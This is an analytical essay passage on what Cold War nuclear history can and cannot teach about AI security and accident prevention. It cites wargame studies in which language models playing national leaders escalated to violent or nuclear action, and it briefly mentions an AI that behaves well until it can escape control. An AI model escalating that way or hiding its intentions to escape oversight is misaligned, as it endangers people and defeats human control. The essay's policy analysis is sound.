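Some experimental evidence suggests that this could go badly. In a 2024 study that Fujimoto and Benz summarize, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models are now old, and another language model decided what happened after each move, so the study is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real crisis. But Fujimoto and Benz report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not remove the problem.

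### Everyday use and private owners

The last safeguards against a mistaken nuclear launch have had few real tests, but people use AI systems constantly, which gives developers far more evidence of faults. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but the fault would almost certainly appear in a million ordinary tasks.

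This weakens the Cold War warning for common faults, but much less for rare disasters or for a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control. Developers also have to learn from the failures they see, and NORAD did not even count its computers' false messages until June 1980.

AI companies also face a commercial pressure that the armed forces didn't. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts AI with the American policy of nuclear "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. The armed forces guard nuclear weapons so that almost nobody can use one, while AI companies make money by getting their products to as many people as possible. A company that holds back a model loses sales as well as falling behind its rivals.

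Private companies also build most advanced AI systems. In 2023 they built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. This has some advantages for accident prevention. The government owned the W69 warhead and was also supposed to judge whether it was safe enough. It has less reason to protect a private company from embarrassment than to protect itself. Victims can sue the company, and employees can resign and criticize it in public. A secret government project would remove much of this advantage, so the Cold War warning about secrecy applies more strongly to proposals for such a project than to companies as they operate now.

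AI company executives nevertheless answer mainly to investors and face fewer checks than a president does. As War on the Rocks notes, voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order.

Private ownership does not have to mean weak oversight. De La Bruyère and Picarsic (2025) note that when Congress opened nuclear technology to American companies in 1954, it kept those companies under federal regulation. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

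Precautions have greater downsides for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI has civilian uses. Leaving a nuclear weapon in storage deprives the public of nothing apart from any lost deterrence, but delaying an AI system may delay new medicines. This strengthens the case for moving quickly but weakens the case for denying researchers and businesses access to advanced models, so it doesn't favour security-first policies as a whole.

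Civilian uses of AI also make agreements harder to verify. Klyman and Piliero explain that nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium enrichment or plutonium extraction, so inspectors can look for those activities. They see no similar line between civilian and weapons uses of AI, since a system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

### No Hiroshima

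Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, and nobody could doubt what they did. AI has had no comparable disaster. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* reports that writers in Foreign Affairs think the AI incidents of 2026 were too ambiguous and too far from most people's lives to produce lasting political pressure.

Even recognizing that a rival has built a dangerous system could be difficult. After the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. The Modern War Institute's essay suggests that the arrival of superintelligence is unlikely to produce a sign as clear as those particles.

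But although people agreed after Hiroshima that the bomb was terrible, they did not agree on what to do about it. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* reports that the magazine's editor called for a powerful international authority over the bomb within days of the attack. *One World or None*, a 1946 book that made a similar case, became a bestseller. The Soviet Union nonetheless rejected the American plan for international control, and a long arms race followed.

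Hiroshima was also a deliberate attack, so it gave governments more reason to fear an enemy's bomb than an accident with their own. The crashes, false alarms and unsafe warheads of the Cold War all came after it. The lack of a comparable AI catastrophe therefore makes little difference to the strength of the Cold War warning. If AI causes a catastrophe, the political response will probably depend on who seems responsible. A rival's attack would strengthen the case for security-first policies, while an accident at a leading American laboratory might weaken it.

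### One case, chosen in hindsight

People studying AI chose the Cold War as a comparison knowing how it turned out. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe worried about relying on this single case and about biases in the historical record. Ord pointed out that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

A single case establishes little about how often security measures backfire. Suppose we knew only that they had backfired in one technology, and had no prior idea how often this happens. The method that Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms would give a best estimate that they backfire in two out of three technologies, with a 95 percent range of 16 to 99 percent. If someone picked the case because the measures had backfired, even that estimate is unjustified, because they could have found such a case whether backfiring was rare or common.

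Fujimoto and Benz chose nuclear weapons because they think the dangers are comparable to those of AI, and that no other history has as much evidence of hostile superpowers building agreements they could check. They also say that AI researchers already know the basic ideas, and that using several comparisons would have fragmented their argument. Familiarity is a good reason to use the nuclear example to explain an idea, but it doesn't make the example typical.

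The comparison also depends on which years of the Cold War are used. In his Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argues that the superpowers reached stable deterrence by dealing with each other repeatedly. He thinks AI is changing too quickly for that and is better compared to Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. On this view, the tense years before 1963 are a better guide than the 1970s. But even in 1962, the two governments had dealt with the bomb for longer than anyone has dealt with today's AI agents.

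Comparing measures within the Cold War helps a little, because some probably reduced the total risk of war, as submarines did, while others, such as readiness to launch on warning, probably increased it. These comparisons aren't independent, though, because many of the same officials and institutions were involved. They show how a security measure can cause accidents, but not how often that happens with other technologies.

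A fairer test would first list every dangerous technology that rival states hurried to develop, including chemical weapons, rockets and military aircraft, and then check how often measures against the rival caused accidents. It could show that the nuclear case was unusual. Hatz found some studies that compare several technologies, but mostly to learn how to govern them.

### Would another comparison fit better?

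Researchers at the University of Cambridge have suggested 55 analogies for AI, according to Klyman and Piliero. Three of the more obvious ones are somewhat useful for understanding the conflict between security and accident prevention.

| Feature of AI | Nuclear weapons | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states press for speed or secrecy | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in military programs |
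| Frequent small failures provide lessons | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The danger can multiply after an escape | No | No | No | Yes |
| Private owners answer to an outside regulator | No | Yes | Often | Sometimes |

Aviation has the best methods for learning from mistakes. Hatz describes work by Ortega, who wants AI developers to decide in advance which events they must report, as airlines and nuclear plants do. But a security measure in aviation also created a new danger. After 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and then deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. An AI laboratory that guards only against outsiders could have a similar problem if the danger comes from its own model.

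Nuclear power is a better source of rules for private companies than nuclear weapons are. Hatz cites proposals that AI developers, like reactor operators, must show that certain risks are below a limit before they proceed. Another proposal borrows from nuclear liability law, under which the operator pays for an accident up to a limit and must carry insurance or rely on a government guarantee. But power companies rarely fear that a rival country will gain a decisive military advantage from its reactors, so their experience is more useful for preventing accidents than for deciding how much accident risk to accept because of a rival.

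Biosecurity is probably the best comparison for containment, because a stolen or escaped pathogen can multiply and cannot be recalled. Many of the precautions that keep thieves out of a laboratory also keep microbes in. Klyman and Piliero suggest treating a potentially dangerous AI system like research that makes a pathogen more harmful, so companies would have to assess its risks in a secure facility before deploying it. They also see some value in having one agency authorize risky laboratories and another decide when to shut them down, so that officials could close a laboratory without admitting their own mistake.

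The history of biological weapons gives a second example of an accident hidden by secrecy. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The accident involved a different technology but happened during the same Cold War, so it is only partly independent evidence.
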